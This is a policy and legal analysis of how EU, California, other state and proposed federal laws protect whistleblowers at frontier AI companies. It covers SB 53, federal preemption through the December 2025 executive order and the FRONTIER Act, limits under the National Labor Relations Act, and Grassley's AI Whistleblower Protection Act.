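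Most frontier AI staff work in California, which seriously limits how much EU whistleblower law can protect them. An engineer there can report to Brussels, but EU law may do little to help if the company then dismisses the engineer. California's general whistleblower statute does not cover breaches of European law. The engineer would be safer if the same facts also showed a breach of SB 53, and safer still if the engineer also reported them to California's Attorney General.

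It is also unclear how much employees have used the European system. As of December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, what they concerned, or whether any led to an investigation. The protection against retaliation has been in force for only four months, too short for many disputes to reach a court.

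## Can federal law displace the state rules?

Congress could override the states' frontier AI laws, though it had not done so by December 2026. President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws by executive order, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. General employment and whistleblower statutes are less likely to be overridden, because most federal proposals target laws written specifically for AI. In California, however, those statutes mainly protect reports of lawbreaking, so they would be less useful to AI staff if the state's AI laws were overridden.

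### How preemption works

Preemption rests on the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly forbid states from regulating a subject. Courts can infer preemption if federal law covers a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law*, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI adds that Congress can give a federal agency the power to preempt state law.

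Voluntary commitments, such as the self-regulation that AI executives endorsed at their meeting with Trump in September 2026, do not preempt state law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that joins such a scheme must still obey SB 53. To be protected, a Californian employee who reports a broken voluntary promise still needs reason to believe that the company also broke a law.

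### The executive order and the Justice Department

Trump's order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- A task force at the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband money.
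- Other agencies consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order's exceptions for child safety, AI infrastructure and the state's own use of AI apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, not to the lawsuits or funding conditions. The order has no exception for labour or whistleblower law. The phrase "State AI laws" describes SB 53 exactly, but it is a poor description of a statute like section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers every employer in the state.

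In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which the order criticises by name. Colorado's legislature replaced that law with a narrower one in May. The department does not appear to have challenged SB 53.

If it did, it would probably rely on two arguments mentioned in the order. The first is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court made harder to prove in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The second, that mandatory disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech, is a more serious threat to SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain content.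 California could answer that SB 53 requires facts about a product's safety, not opinions on controversial speech.

Neither argument works well against the rules on retaliation. A ban on dismissing a whistleblower in San Francisco regulates conduct inside California and does not force the company to publish anything.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) nevertheless warned companies not to expect simpler rules soon, because preemption faced political resistance.

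Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In July they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier AI rules as the FRONTIER Act. According to PRIA's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would bar states from creating new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and enforce general laws that do not target developers.

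Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days.

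None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the House bill after its referral to committee on 23 July. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then take control. Before the election, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

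The election probably makes broad preemption less likely, but it does not rule out a compromise. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, and Trump can veto a federal safety law that leaves the state laws in place. Other bills, including the GUARDRAILS Acts listed in Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, would cancel his executive order, but he could veto those too.

### Are general employment laws safer?

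The table shows how the main federal measures would probably affect California's rules.

| Measure | SB 53's safety duties | SB 53's whistleblower section | General whistleblower statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits under the executive order | Possible target | Possible target, but harder to attack | Unlikely target |
| Great American AI Act draft | Blocked for three years | Unclear | Kept |
| FRONTIER Act | Largely blocked, with no end date | Probably kept, though the anonymous channel is less certain | Kept |

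SB 53's whistleblower section, 1107.1, is in the Labor Code, but that would not protect it from preemption, because a court would look at what the section does, and it applies only to frontier developers. Under the Great American AI Act draft, California could argue that the section regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it develops a model. The developer could reply that the section exists to control the risks of development. The FRONTIER Act threatens the ban on retaliation less, because the ban does not fall clearly within any of the three areas where the bill restricts states. But SB 53's requirement for an anonymous internal channel looks more like incident reporting.

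Laws on how employers use AI would also be fairly safe. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* concludes that the June draft would leave California's rules on automated employment decisions and New York City's hiring law intact.

So general statutes are less likely to be preempted, but they could still lose much of their value. In December 2025 a group of whistleblower organisations and individuals argued in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that preemption would leave employees with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". This is a good description of what would happen in California if Congress removed SB 53's safety duties without replacing them. It is less true of New York and Illinois, whose general statutes also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger.

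It is also less true of a bill that creates federal duties. Section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations, so a Californian employee could rely on it when reporting a breach of the FRONTIER Act. This matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). PRIA's summary does mention a confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but that would not in itself protect employees from dismissal.

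### The limits set by federal labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 can also displace state employment laws. The act protects most private-sector employees who form unions or act together over their working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board enforces it. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the Supreme Court held that states generally may not regulate conduct that the act arguably protects or prohibits. Congress had wanted one expert body to apply a single national policy, and state rulings could contradict that policy.

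California tested this limit in 2025. The federal board had been unable to decide cases since January, when Trump dismissed one of its members and left it without a quorum. In September Governor Newsom signed AB 288, which let a state board that normally deals with public employees hear private-sector cases when the federal board could not act or took too long. The federal board sued in October. In December a federal judge blocked the law while the case continued.

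A state may be unable to take over federal labour enforcement even if the federal agency has stopped working. Frontier AI is different because Congress has not created a federal enforcement system that would exclude the states.

Whistleblower statutes mostly avoid the *Garmon* rule because they protect workers as individuals. The California Court of Appeal held this in the case about Google's secrecy rules, though a federal court might disagree.

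### Can employees act together over AI safety?

The National Labor Relations Act may itself protect some AI staff. To be protected, employees don't need a union, but they must act together, or on behalf of a group, for "mutual aid or protection". The difficulty is that their action must concern their interests as employees.

In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report excessive heat in a nursing home. The board held that the act did not protect the call, because the nurses were concerned about the residents rather than their own working conditions. Researchers who jointly warn that a model endangers the public are in a similar position. Attacking the employer's product in public is riskier still. In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for distributing leaflets that criticised their station's programmes without mentioning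 their labour dispute.

AI employees have a better claim if they connect safety to their own jobs. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter did this by objecting to retaliation and non-disparagement terms. Safety testers who complain together about impossible deadlines also have a reasonable case. The OpenAI employees' petition on "pacing" is harder to classify. If it was mainly a proposal about how fast the industry should develop AI, the act probably does not cover it.

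The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so a researcher who manages a team may have no protection under it. Employees have only six months to file a charge, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed have until about the start of April 2027. The National Labor Relations Board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages.

Using the federal act could also complicate a state claim. The more clearly employees acted together over working conditions, the more easily the company can argue that federal law displaces the state claim about the same conduct. A careful lawyer would base the federal charge on the joint action and the state claim on a separate report of lawbreaking.

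### Staff elsewhere and developers that move

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based, but Gantt reads its protections for staff as covering only California-based employees. That reading fits how California courts usually treat employment law. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), for example, the California Supreme Court applied the state's rules on pay statements to flight crew who did most of their work in California, or who were based there and did not work mainly in any one state.

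By the same reasoning, SB 53 should protect a safety researcher who works mainly in San Francisco for a company headquartered elsewhere. It probably does not protect a colleague in the company's Seattle office, even if that colleague reports a breach of SB 53 to California's Attorney General.

An employee in London may be better protected than the one in Seattle. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to someone's health or safety. It also covers disclosures about breaches of foreign law, which could include SB 53. But it protects disclosures to listed British regulators much more readily than disclosures to an American official.

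California could still enforce SB 53 against a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept offices or customers in California. A developer with neither would have strong constitutional objections. Employees who stayed in California would keep their rights, and the state's Labor Code generally prevents employers from making them accept another state's law as a condition of employment.

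Employees who moved to Texas would lose much more. The Texas Whistleblower Act covers only public employees, and the state's main exception to at-will employment protects people dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime. A developer could therefore weaken whistleblower protection by moving its safety team, while still selling its models in California.

### One national rule or several state rules?

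A federal law could close that gap by protecting staff in every state, and could give an expert agency powers that the states lack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PRIA, breaking such an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

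The federal proposals would also fix a weakness in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face hack under that draft.

The sponsors' main argument is that companies need one standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters, who contrasts the bill's uniform rules with "a fifty-state patchwork". For frontier AI, the patchwork so far consists of three laws with nearly identical definitions. It could become a real problem if the states' deadlines, audit rules and computing thresholds diverge further. SB 53 already offers one solution by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept reporting under an equivalent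 federal standard instead of the state's own.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. A company can support uniform rules because they are cheaper to follow, but it also benefits if those rules stop states from adopting stricter ones.

Opponents of preemption object to its timing and length. ARI points out that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, although the private auditing market it depends on would take years to develop. The bill also has no end date for preemption, so states would stay blocked even if the federal system failed. More than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, wrote to Congress in June to oppose the earlier draft's preemption clause.

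State laws have also given Congress models to copy. The federal bills borrow SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports, and their audits resemble those in Illinois's law. If Congress had blocked state legislation in July 2025, it would have had less to copy. A federal minimum that let states go further would preserve this benefit, but companies would still face several sets of rules. If Congress insists on preemption, delaying it until federal auditors and officials are ready would be safer.

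### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would protect employees without replacing state safety rules. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it is not limited to frontier developers. They could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI;
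- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the House version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), whistleblowers could report to a manager, a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. A whistleblower who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. The rules of proof resemble California's, and an employer could not require arbitration first.

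Unlike SB 53, this bill would protect salespeople, and contractors who tested a model, if they warned the authorities that the model helps users make biological weapons. Gantt also gives the example of models that contribute to psychotic episodes. These would probably count as a danger to public health under the federal bill but not as a catastrophic risk in California.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" gives employers a ready defence, because a developer that added a weak safeguard to a dangerous model could say it had responded. They also note that the bill protects reports of federal violations but not reports of breaches of state AI law such as SB 53. It would not cover people who go to the press, or staff of outside evaluation organisations who report the developer whose model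 they tested. Unlike California's law, it has no 90-day presumption of retaliation.

The bill's deadlines may also conflict. It gives employees up to six years to go to court, but they must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedures for aviation whistleblowers, which set a 90-day limit. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who relied on the longer period might lose the claim.

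The House text has no clause displacing state law, so Californian employees could probably use both systems. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal law protecting nuclear whistleblowers did not stop a laboratory technician who had lost her job after reporting radioactive contamination from suing for emotional distress under state law. Congress could still add a preemption clause as part of a deal. The whistleblower organisations support S. 1792 but oppose such a deal, because they want employees to have both federal protection and state safety laws whose breaches employees can report.

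S. 1792 has support from both parties, but it went to the Senate's health and labour committee in May 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If neither version becomes law before 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the proposal.
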